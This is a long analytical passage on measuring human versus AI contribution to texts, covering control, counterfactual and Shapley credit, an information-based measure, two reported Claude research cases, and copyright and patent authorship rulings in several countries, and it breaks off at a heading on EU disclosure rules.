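Dr. Harfe's condition that each essay represent the student's own perspective is about human control. Control here means how far a person determined a work's substance or expression. It is separate from origin, and all four combinations of the two occur.

| | The credited person had much control | The credited person had little control |
|---|---|---|
| **A person produced the words** | Dictation: a manager speaks a letter and an assistant types it | Ghostwritten speech: a politician reads out a text that a speechwriter planned and wrote |
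| **A machine produced the words** | Detailed specification: a lawyer tells a model what every clause must do and corrects the draft until it complies | Unread AI post: someone publishes a chatbot's answer to a one-line request |

A label based on origin puts the lawyer's contract in the same class as the unread post. The ghostwritten speech shows that we have to specify whose control we mean, because the speechwriter and the politician are both human, but the speechwriter had plenty and the politician had very little.

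Control also requires more than causing a text to exist. The person behind text E caused every word of it by typing the request, but decided almost none of its content. One way to tell control from causation is to ask whether the text would have changed if the person had held the opposite view. The author of text C would have written a different outline, and C would have argued the opposite. E would have come out the same, because the request contained no opinion.

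*Why "100% AI-Generated" Is a Verdict, Not a Fact* (2026), an opinion piece on a Springer Nature site for researchers, uses control as one of three tests, along with who supplied the intellectual content and who takes responsibility for the claims. It describes a doctoral candidate who had a model translate the final draft of a thesis into English, after which a detection system flagged it. Judged by where its wording came from, the thesis is machine text, like the essay translated from Polish. The piece considers it the candidate's own work, because people are in control when they can understand, verify, modify and overrule what the tool produces.

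Taken literally, that definition is too broad. The person behind E could also have read, checked and rewritten the post, but did none of these things. The piece also says that polishing leaves the author in complete control, but that is true only if the author would notice a model replacing "because" with "although". Control has to mean something the person did, and being able to step in is only a precondition.

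### Dividing up the work

The sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker into three roles in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator physically produces the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the one whose position the words establish. When a press secretary reads out a statement on the president's behalf, the secretary is the animator, a colleague may be the author, and the president is the principal.

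Goffman gave the choice of sentiments and wording to a single role, but in text C the person chose the sentiments and the model the wording, and in text D it is largely the other way round. A model makes a poor principal because it has no reputation or office for the words to commit. So whoever posts E under their own name is its principal, despite never having read it. This matches how people would assign blame if E were false, but it means that a principal may have had no control over the text.

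In a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation. In the version now most often cited, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Texts C and E both belong at level 5 because a person approved what the machine had written, though only the person behind C read it first. The scale ranks levels by who has the authority to decide, and it does not measure whether they use it.

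Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) added that a designer can automate four stages separately: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For an essay these might be gathering material, working out what it implies, choosing the claims and writing the sentences. C and D then look quite different, because the machine did the last stage of C, while in D it did the first three and the person redid much of the last. Whether the machine has a stake in the result doesn't matter on this account. With an autopilot, for example, the worry is whether the pilot is still paying attention.

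Scientific journals use a finer list, the CRediT taxonomy, which has 14 contributor roles, including conceptualization, validation, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. Contributors can share a role or hold several. Since the roles describe tasks, a model could in principle fill some of them. In practice, journals assign the roles to authors, who must answer for the work, and a model can't do that because it faces no consequences.

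| Text | Author, in Goffman's sense | Level of automation | Stages the machine did | CRediT roles that fit the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The person | 1 | None | None |
| B | The person, with some wording from the model | 5 | Part of the writing | Reviewing and editing |
| C | The person for sentiments, the model for wording | 5 | The writing | Original draft |
| D | The model for sentiments, the person for most wording | 4 | Everything up to the rewrite | Conceptualization, original draft |
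| E | The model | 5, in form only | All four | Conceptualization, original draft |

The philosopher Michael Bratman's "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992) sets three conditions for judging whether such work is joint. The participants must respond to each other's intentions and actions, each must be committed to the joint activity, and each must be committed to supporting the other's part in it. Two singers who keep perfect time fail the last condition if neither would help the other with a forgotten line.

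A chatbot is highly responsive, and it will help a struggling writer who asks, but it may not be committed to the essay. If it has no stake in the essay, it has no reason of its own to see it finished, and its involvement ends when the person closes the window. On that reading, nobody cooperates with a chatbot in Bratman's sense, and B, C and D are all human work done with a complex tool, however much of the thinking the tool did. Someone who thinks it is enough to behave reliably as a committed partner would can call C a cooperation. E isn't cooperation on either reading, because the person didn't respond to anything the model wrote.

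### Picking one of 50 drafts

The human and machine shares of the words in a text add up to 100%, once someone has decided how to count mixed tokens. Their contributions to the result generally don't, although people who want a single figure for AI involvement usually assume they do. If a safe opens only with two keys and two people hold one each, neither could have opened it without the other. Each person made the whole difference between a shut safe and an open one, so their contributions add up to 200%.

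Suppose a person asks a chatbot for 50 drafts of an advertisement, always recognizes the best one, and publishes it unchanged. Each draft's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100. A random draft then has an average quality of 50, while the best of $n$ drafts has an average quality of $100n/(n+1)$, or about 98 for 50 drafts.

By word share, the machine's contribution is 100%. A counterfactual measure compares the result with what would have happened without one of the parties. If software would otherwise have published a random draft, the person's choice of draft added 48 of the 98 points. If the person would have written nothing without the chatbot, the chatbot added all 98.

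The economist Lloyd Shapley (1953) proposed a way to make the shares add up. It imagines the parties joining in every possible order, notes how much each one adds on arrival, and takes the average. With two parties there are two orders, so the person's share is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,v(\text{person}) + \frac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{machine})\big]$$

where $v$ is the value that a party or a pair can produce. Here that is half of 0 plus half of 48, or 24 points out of 98.

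The answer depends heavily on what each party would have done alone.

| What would have happened otherwise | Person's counterfactual share | Machine's counterfactual share | Sum | Shapley shares (person, machine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishes a random draft; the person writes nothing | 49% | 100% | 149% | 24.5%, 75.5% |
| Nobody asks for any drafts; the person writes nothing | 100% | 100% | 200% | 50%, 50% |
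| Software publishes a random draft; the person writes one worth 60 | 49% | 39% | 88% | 55%, 45% |

The last row sums to less than 100% because either party could have produced something passable alone, so their contributions partly overlap. The advertisement is the same in all three rows, and so is its AI share, 100%. Shapley's method always distributes exactly the whole value, but no observation can confirm how it splits the surplus from working together.

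Oddly, the person's measured contribution also grows as the machine writes more drafts. With 5 drafts instead of 50, the best is worth about 83 and picking adds only 33. The contribution would drop to zero if the person picked blindly, though the published text wouldn't show this. If all 50 drafts make the same argument, choosing among them gives the person control over the wording but not the substance.

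### Measuring how much information the person supplied

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure that avoids guessing what people would have done alone. They compare how surprising the output is with and without the person's input. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the model would write a text $y$ with no input, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that it would write it given the person's input $x$, then

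$$I(y) = -\log p(y), \qquad I(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x), \qquad \phi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

$I(y)$ is the total information in the text, and $\phi$ is the share of it that the input accounts for. Suppose the model would write a paragraph with probability $2^{-120}$ without a prompt and $2^{-30}$ when given the person's notes. The paragraph contains 120 bits, and the notes leave 30 of them unexplained, so the human contribution is 90/120, or 75%.

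To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items from each of four kinds of writing (paper abstracts, news, patent abstracts and poems). They had models either polish the original or write a new text from a summary, a title or, except for poems, just a subject. The scores fell in that order for every kind of writing. Three annotators also judged which case in each of 1,500 pairs had more human input, and they agreed with the measure 95.9% of the time. That figure overstates the agreement, because Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements involved gaps below 0.2. When the original model's probabilities aren't public, as with ChatGPT, another model's can be used instead. In real chat logs, one editing request scored 92.9% and one request for creative writing scored 16.1%.

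The measure works in some cases where a word count fails. The translated essay should get a high score, since the Polish original leaves the model few choices. Text B should also score high, and text E should score low. Text C's score would depend on how detailed the outline was, which seems right.

But measuring a person's contribution by information can give odd results. Someone who asks for an essay on a predictable thesis gets little credit for it because the model was likely to write that anyway, even if the person reached the thesis after months of thought. Someone who pastes another chatbot's answer into the prompt gets credit for all of it. Even in the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that stood in for human input.

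The formula also ignores anything the person does after the model produces its output. In text D the person rewrote the machine's first draft, but $\phi$ would score only that draft, and the score would be low. It would not count picking from 50 drafts either. Even if it did, a choice among 50 equally likely drafts conveys only $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. If a draft has 400 tokens carrying 2 bits each, the choice accounts for 0.7% of its information, whereas the counterfactual measure credits the picker with 49% of its value. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that human editing and selection can be significant creative input, and that informational contribution is not the same as creativity or originality.

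They also offer a version for readers who have only the finished text. It estimates the least information a person must have supplied for a model to have plausibly written the text, and it matched the annotators' judgments on 92.9% of the same pairs. The estimate is sensible as a lower limit, but it depends on how closely the text resembles what a model would write, so a predictable essay that someone wrote entirely alone could score near zero.

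### Two discoveries

How much control the human had matters more in scientific work, because credit for a discovery goes to whoever made it and the wording hardly matters. In two cases from the autumn of 2026 involving Anthropic's Claude models, people disagree about how much of the work humans directed.

#### The enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found a system named ART in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". ART combines an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene and a long run of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

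Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the team gave Claude one brief, to find new systems of this enzyme type in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. An agent found ART, the CRISPR-like system, outside the main search. It noticed the repeats "by eye" while reading raw DNA and searched the literature before reporting them. Human scientists did the laboratory tests.

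Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) relays the objections. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept unpublished drafts in a private Claude account, says his work describes the same patterns. He doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took it, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and says such systems do "grunt work" well when experts orchestrate them. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the shift is real, because an agent took a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

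These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. People chose the type of enzyme, the database and the brief. The agents gathered and analyzed the material and decided what to follow up, including the side path that led to ART. People then chose what to take from 19 reports into the laboratory. This was like picking one of the 50 drafts, except that they could test their choice. A log of 21.5 hours without human input is good evidence about the middle stages, though it comes from the company itself. We can't tell from it how much expertise went into the brief, or whether the team had tried other briefs first.

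If Mestre is right that he was first, the world would probably have learned of ART without Claude, so the whole project's counterfactual contribution shrinks. The agents' control over the search would stay the same unless his material had somehow reached them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations.

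According to this summary, the same article objects that asking whether Claude itself made a discovery allows only two answers, breakthrough or failure. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* rejects the view that a discoverer must have competence, self-awareness or general understanding. In their view, discovery depends on successfully dealing with a gap in knowledge. On that account, Claude's lack of human-like understanding wouldn't disqualify it, and Harrington's objection is the relevant one, because it concerns which gap the agents closed.

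#### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid, so only the division of labor between Alpöge and Claude is still open to argument.

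*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he set himself and Claude to work on a combination of two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, then guided the pair to the right full-scale setting for it. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gives an example for mathematicians. The proof grew out of Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem. That argument relies on a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Ideas from the toy problem led him and Claude to try imitating that notion with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, Claude was selecting decisions as well as carrying them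 out, which goes well beyond writing up a person's plan.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the solution needed months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that as far as he can tell current AI could not have done it alone. Testing this counterfactual claim would mean giving Claude the problem without Alpöge's two ideas. If the claim is true, and if Alpöge couldn't have done it alone either, which is likely given the long history of failed attempts, then both were necessary. Each has a counterfactual share of 100%, and Shapley's method gives each half the credit. The split would be the same if either had supplied only one crucial hint. Marcus's claim is therefore compatible with everything in Alpöge's letter, and neither supports putting a percentage on how much Alpöge or Claude contributed.

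The proof also shows that understanding and verification, which the Springer Nature piece groups together, can be separate. Nobody could read its 17 million lines of Lean closely, but anyone with the right software can verify them. Alpöge had very strong assurance that the result was correct without needing to understand each step.

His letter is the best available evidence of who led at each point, but it is one participant's account, and his employer sells Claude. The saved sessions would be better evidence, because Zindulka and colleagues found that people's memory of who came up with which idea is unreliable.

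### Control that outsiders cannot see

A university would have trouble labeling essays by human control, because control comes in degrees and readers can see almost none of the evidence for it. A reader can't tell whether the person behind a fluent essay specified every claim or glanced at a chatbot's answer and approved it. The NeurIPS chairs excluded even careful papers written like text C for this reason. A rule based on unseen effort also favors students who describe their effort best, and a dishonest student can say "I directed it closely" as easily as an honest one.

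The point that control is a matter of degree is the weaker half of the argument. The AI share of a text is also a matter of degree, and institutions handle that by setting a threshold. Control is harder to put on one scale, because a writer can have a lot of control over the argument and little over the wording, but a school could set a standard for each. For example, it could require students to choose the thesis and evidence themselves but let them use AI for the wording.

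The main problem is observing how much control the person had. One reply is that control can be real and important even if the finished work doesn't show it. Courts decide whether a person acted intentionally from records, testimony and cross-examination. The Springer Nature piece recommends a similar approach for journals, treating research notes, raw data and version histories as better evidence than a detector's score. Prompts and saved drafts can show whether claims came from the person before the model wrote anything. An oral examination also helps, but it tests whether students understand the argument now, and someone can learn a chatbot's argument well enough to defend it.

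This reply works when records exist and someone has time to read them. Researchers can arrange that in an experiment by assigning people different amounts of direction to give a model and logging what they do. A teacher with a stack of finished essays usually can't, and a detector that has only the essays can't observe control directly. It may pick up clues, such as unusual specificity, but these don't justify a confident judgment about how much the student directed the work.

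## Copyright and patent tests of human authorship

Copyright offices and courts can require people to explain how they made a work, which a teacher grading essays usually can't. They also have to decide whether a work has a human author and what that person authored, because copyright gives an author exclusive rights, including the right to copy and distribute the work. Their rulings are the most carefully argued rules for labeling work made by people and machines together.

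The American rules rest on two older principles. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so anyone may write about a shipwrecked sailor, but nobody may copy another writer's telling of the story. The expression must also be original. In *Feist* (1991), a dispute over telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that originality requires only a slight amount of creativity, but that hard work cannot substitute for it.

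### Which parts a person authored

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies these principles to AI. The Office's position matters in practice because it examines about half a million applications a year, and registration lets American owners enforce their rights in court. The report distinguishes AI that assists a person's creativity from AI that replaces it. Assistance, such as sharpening a photograph, does not affect copyright. Material generated entirely by AI gets no copyright. For everything in between, the Office looks at what the person contributed.

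The artist Kris Kashtanova made the picture *Rose Enigma* by giving an image generator a hand-drawn illustration along with text prompts. The Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, says in its *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* that the U.S. Copyright Office registered the picture because Kashtanova's drawing was still perceptible in it. The copyright covers elements such as the outline of a mask and the arrangement of stems and rosebuds, but not the realistic three-dimensional rendering or the lighting, which the software produced.

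Some people select, arrange or modify what an AI system produces. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* uses pictures from Midjourney, an image generator. When the U.S. Copyright Office learned this, it replaced the original registration with a narrower one that covers the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The Office's view is that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to count as its author.

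These rules label each part of a work separately. In an example from Mondaq's *US Copyright Office*, a film with AI-generated special effects has copyright even if the effects don't. Applicants must disclaim any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, but a brief description is enough. The Office doesn't ask what proportion of the work each tool produced, so copyright has no equivalent of the 50% threshold that researchers apply to documents. If a person wrote one chapter of a thirty-chapter novel and a model wrote the rest, the person has copyright in that chapter.

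Token labels also apply to parts, but they record who produced each word, whereas copyright depends on who determined the expression. The software generated every pixel of the finished *Rose Enigma*, yet some of the picture's expression is Kashtanova's. The same reasoning makes it easier to label the Polish essay that a model translated into English. The order of the points, the examples and much of the phrasing would still be perceptible in the English version and would belong to the writer, but the model's choices among English words would not.

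### What *Thaler* settled

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image with his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The application said that the machine had created the work autonomously, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court pointed to provisions that make sense only for people, such as the usual copyright term of the author's life plus 70 years and the passing of some rights to a widow or widower. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

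The court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler claimed no part in making the image. Its ruling applies to text E only if the person who typed the one-line request names the chatbot as the author. Hardly anyone does that. People usually publish such texts under their own names, and the dispute is then about what a prompt contributes.

### Why prompting might not be authorship

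The Office's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Copyright protects expression, not ideas.
2. The author of a piece of expression is whoever turned the idea into that expression.
3. A prompt conveys ideas, and the AI system determines how to express them.
4. So the person who wrote the prompt is not the author of the output.

The second premise comes from disputes between people. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data, but she wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was also held not to be an author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), by contrast, Andrien was the author although a printer made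 the copy, because his directions for combining a set of maps were so specific that only mechanical work remained.

These cases place a model somewhere between a typist who takes dictation and an artist who works to a commission, depending on how much of the work it determines. The Office's evidence comes mostly from images. It asked a generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, so the system supplied them, and it also gave the cat a human hand. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" returned twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye color. For text, the Office uses a hypothetical request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, where the system would choose the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

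This supports the third premise for short prompts, but the premise is weaker for long ones. Sookman (2025) objects in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* that copyright can protect an original combination of ideas and already covers more than the literal words, such as a story's plot, dialogue, setting and sequence of events. If a prompt specifies a detailed plot and the output follows it, the prompter could own the copyright in that plot even though a machine wrote every sentence.

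This objection is hard to answer if *Rose Enigma* was decided correctly. A drawing counts as the artist's when it shows through the output, so a detailed outline should count as the writer's when it shows through the finished prose. The Office concedes that a very detailed prompt could contain expressive elements, but replies that the user still doesn't control how the system processes them. That reply works against a claim to the entire output but does little against a claim to only the parts of the prompt that survive in it, which is the most that text C's writer would need to claim.

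#### The camera

In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photograph can have a human author even though a camera makes the image. A company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that photographs have no human author because a machine produces them. The Court noted that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and evoked Wilde's expression.

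Jason Allen used Midjourney to create *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition in 2022, and sued when the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it as submitted. He compares his process to photography, arguing that a camera captures and develops the photograph, yet everyone accepts that the photographer is the author. In the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government agrees that authors may use machines and need not make anything with their own hands, but it sees nothing in Allen's account of his prompts that compares with posing a sitter or arranging the light.

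Many photographers don't arrange their subjects either. Someone who photographs a stranger in the street doesn't control the face, the clothes or the weather, much as a prompter may leave the cat's breed to the software. Letting the software fill in details therefore can't by itself rule out authorship. The government's better point is that photographers own only what they contributed. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a court held that a photographer's copyright in a picture of a girl riding on her father's shoulders did not cover the pose, their clothes or the church behind them. By that standard, a prompter might own a few elements of an image, depending on exactly what the prompts specified. Allen told the Office that revealing his prompts could be like explaining a magic trick, and he won't disclose them.

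#### Chance

A Jackson Pollock painting depends partly on how the paint happens to fall, and an animal may wander into a photographer's frame. The Copyright Office accepts that a work can involve some chance and still have a human author. It says the issue is how much control the person has, not how predictable the result is. Pollock still carried out his idea and determined most of the expression.

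Allen also cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which a court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental change and copyright it. The government answers that the remark wasn't essential to the decision, and that the slip was still the engraver's own. Allen's brief concedes that someone who picks a shell off a beach may not own the shell.

The Office is less consistent about seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a generator's random starting point, so the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report* (2025) summarizes the Office's view that seeds don't create authorship because they can't guarantee perfect consistency. But if predictability isn't the issue, perfect consistency wouldn't help either. A generator that always returned exactly the same cat would still have supplied its breed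 and pose. Variation between outputs is useful only as evidence that the prompt left such details open.

#### Six hundred prompts

Allen says he entered prompts at least 624 times, and each entry produced a grid of four images. He picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations of it, chose a favorite, retouched it in Photoshop, and then enlarged it.

The government replies that effort has been irrelevant since *Feist*, and that an art collector who rejects several attempts by a painter before accepting one doesn't become the painter. It adds that repeated prompting is, in the Office's phrase, "re-rolling" the dice, because it yields more outputs to choose from without giving the person more control over any of them. The Office also rejects "authorship by adoption", the argument by some commenters that choosing the output that best fits one's vision is itself a creative act.

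The dice comparison fits someone who submits the same prompt 624 times. Picking one of the roughly 2,500 resulting images, if all were equally likely, conveys about 11 bits of information, which is twice as much as picking one of 50 drafts but still very little for a picture. But Allen says he revised his prompts as he went, which changes the odds in a way that re-rolling a die does not. According to the brief, nothing in the record suggests that Midjourney took the first 623 prompts into account when it processed the 624th. Allen presumably remembered them, though, and a person who adjusts each prompt after seeing the last result is directing the outcome to some extent, even if Midjourney processes each prompt independently. Sookman similarly argues that rejecting one output after another could add up to control. Whether it did here depends on whether the later prompts specified particular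 visual elements or only described the general idea better, and only the withheld prompts could show that.

The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending in late May, and no decision had emerged by early December. The decision may not resolve much. The Office says it would probably have registered the work if Allen had disclaimed the Midjourney image, so the judge could uphold the refusal because of the missing disclaimer, without ruling on how much control prompts provide. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only send his application back for reconsideration. Its brief also sets aside newer tools, which let people change an image step by step with plain instructions. The Office has said it might reach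 a different conclusion about prompts if they came to control the expression closely.

### The joint-author test

The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI to a person who claims to be a co-author. A machine can't legally be a co-author, but co-authorship cases show what a human has to contribute. Describing what a commissioned work should look like isn't enough.

*Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000) sets a stricter test. Jefri Aalmuhammed, a consultant on Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*, coached actors, rewrote passages of the script and helped to create scenes. An appeals court accepted that he might have contributed copyrightable material, but held that he was not an author of the film. It considered whether he had control over the work, whether he and the filmmakers had shown that they intended to be co-authors, and whether the film's appeal depended on both sides' contributions, with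 neither side's share separable. The court said that control will often be the most important factor, and Lee and the studio had it.

In text C, the two requirements are split between the person and the model. The person had control, and could reject any sentence, but may have contributed little expression beyond the outline. The model contributed nearly all the expression but had no control over what happened to it. If a human ghostwriter had done the model's part, a court would have to choose between two people with partial claims. Because a chatbot did it, the prose may have no author, in which case anyone could copy it.

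Control in this sense is also easy to have, since even the person behind text E could have rejected the chatbot's answer. Allen could cite the *Aalmuhammed* test in his favor, because he alone decided what to keep. But the test is for deciding which of several contributors counts as an author, and a claimant who contributed no expression fails before control is considered.

### Other countries' answers

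The United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 is unusual in granting copyright in works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author, and it protects the work for 50 years, usually a shorter term than a human author's work gets.

It is difficult to decide who made the arrangements. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the programmer of a pool-playing video game, not the player, was the author of the successive images on the screen. By playing, the player had influenced which images appeared, but had contributed no artistic skill. Someone who types one line into a chatbot might be like that player, in which case the company that made the chatbot could own text E. In a 2024 consultation, the government asked whether to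 abolish the rule.

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man named Li, who had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and found it illustrating someone else's article. The court held that his choice of prompts, his settings and his successive adjustments reflected his own intellectual effort and aesthetic judgment, and awarded him 500 yuan. The US Copyright Office considers the same kinds of choices insufficient in Allen's case. The two bodies disagree about what counts as determining expression, so more facts about either picture would not resolve the disagreement.

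Later Chinese claimants have lost for lack of records. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because she couldn't reproduce them or provide records of how she had developed them. The same year, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had only re-created the process afterwards. The US Copyright Office treats variation between outputs as a sign that the user lacks control. In these cases the variation created a problem of proof, because rerunning a prompt doesn't produce the same picture. Allen would probably have had trouble in Beijing too, because he kept his prompts secret.

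European courts require a work to be the author's own intellectual creation, meaning that it must show a person's free and creative choices. In 2023 a court in Prague rejected a claim to a picture that the claimant said he had made by asking DALL·E, another image generator, to show two people signing a contract, with only their hands visible. The court held that he hadn't proved he made it and that a prompt of this kind conveys an idea. In February 2026 the Munich Local Court refused copyright in three logos made by prompting, but accepted that a prompter could in principle be an author if their creative choices dominated the result.

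India's copyright office registered a work with an AI tool as co-author, then threatened a year later to cancel the registration, according to Managing IP's *Why there's hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling*.

### Who conceived the invention

Patents protect inventions, so inventorship depends largely on the idea and not the wording. In the United States, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, meaning they formed in their mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Having a general research goal, or building and testing the invention after it is conceived, doesn't make someone an inventor.

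In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. In February 2024, the Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions made with AI. It adapted the test for joint inventors, under which a person had to have contributed significantly to each claimed invention. The agency withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now applies the joint-inventor test only when more than one person contributed, and it treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. The examiner asks only whether a person conceived the invention. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the patent and copyright offices nor the courts have drawn a clear line for how much a person must contribute to get a patent or a copyright.

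Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, then makes and tests the one it proposes and finds that it works. On a strict reading of conception, no human invented the molecule, because the chemist had a goal but the definite idea came from the model. Comparing the model to laboratory equipment gives only weak support for calling the chemist the inventor. Nobody would say that a machine for screening chemicals conceived the compound it picked out, but people chose the compounds it tested, whereas the model came up with the molecule.

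Patent law treats mixed texts in nearly the opposite way to copyright law. If text C describes a new bicycle brake, the person who supplied the outline and the claims conceived the brake and can be its inventor, but the copyright in the prose is doubtful. If text D describes the brake, the person who rewrote the sentences has copyright in the new wording, but the design came from the machine.

### The five texts under each test

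The table applies these tests to the five texts. Most of the AI rulings concern pictures, so the entries for text are predictions. The last column assumes that each text describes an invention that is new in that text.

| Text | US copyright | UK rule | Beijing's 2023 approach | US inventor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The person, for everything | The person | The person | The person |
| B | The person, except for substantial wording the model added | The person | The person | The person |
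| C | The person, for any expression from the outline that shows in the prose | The person, as author or as the one who made the arrangements | Probably the person, given records of the outline and checks | The person |
| D | The person, for the rewritten sentences and any new arrangement | The person, at least for the rewritten sentences | The person, for the rewriting | Probably nobody |
| E | Nobody | Whoever made the arrangements, either the user or the AI company | Probably nobody, since one line shows little creative input | Probably nobody |

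The tests all agree on A and nearly agree on B. They disagree on C and D, and under the UK rule even E has an owner.

### Whether a property test should define AI involvement

Lawyers have worked on the boundary between human and machine authorship for much longer than the makers of AI detectors have. In 1965 the head of the Copyright Office, Abraham Kaminstein, asked whether a computer was merely an "assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed a work's literary, artistic or musical expression. That question is still useful for texts B to E. The legal rules also allow different verdicts on different parts of a document, and decisions come with published reasons that the losing side can challenge. A university could adopt much of this by asking which parts of an essay the student determined and judging wording and ideas separately, as copyright and patent law together do.

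The absence of copyright doesn't show that a machine was involved. The Supreme Court found the telephone listings in *Feist* too unoriginal for copyright, although a telephone company had compiled them in the ordinary way. If "AI" meant "no human copyright", an alphabetical list that someone typed by hand would be AI work. Because the bar for creativity is low, a copyright test could also classify work as human when its ideas came from a machine. A student who had a chatbot devise an argument and then rewrote its sentences could truthfully claim copyright in the essay's wording.

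These oddities come from copyright's purpose, which is to encourage people to create things and to decide who can stop others from copying them. The Office recommended against new rights for AI-generated material, citing possible harm to human authors. A legislature can reasonably weigh such effects, and the British Parliament reached a different decision, but neither decision changes how anyone made a particular text. Whether a student used AI shouldn't depend on which country the student lives in.

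Legal labels also depend heavily on applicants' honesty. Allen's application didn't mention AI, and the Office found out because the picture had become national news. Examiners then questioned him and relied largely on his answers. Even so, the applicant has to give an account that others can check. A teacher could ask for the same kind of short statement the Office wanted from Allen, saying which parts the software made.

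## Disclosure rules and what they count as AI involvement

Disclosure rules determine what a reader, buyer or editor can find out about how someone made a work, whereas copyright determines who owns it. One article of the European Union's AI Act contains two disclosure rules for text, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same news report.

### One article, two labels

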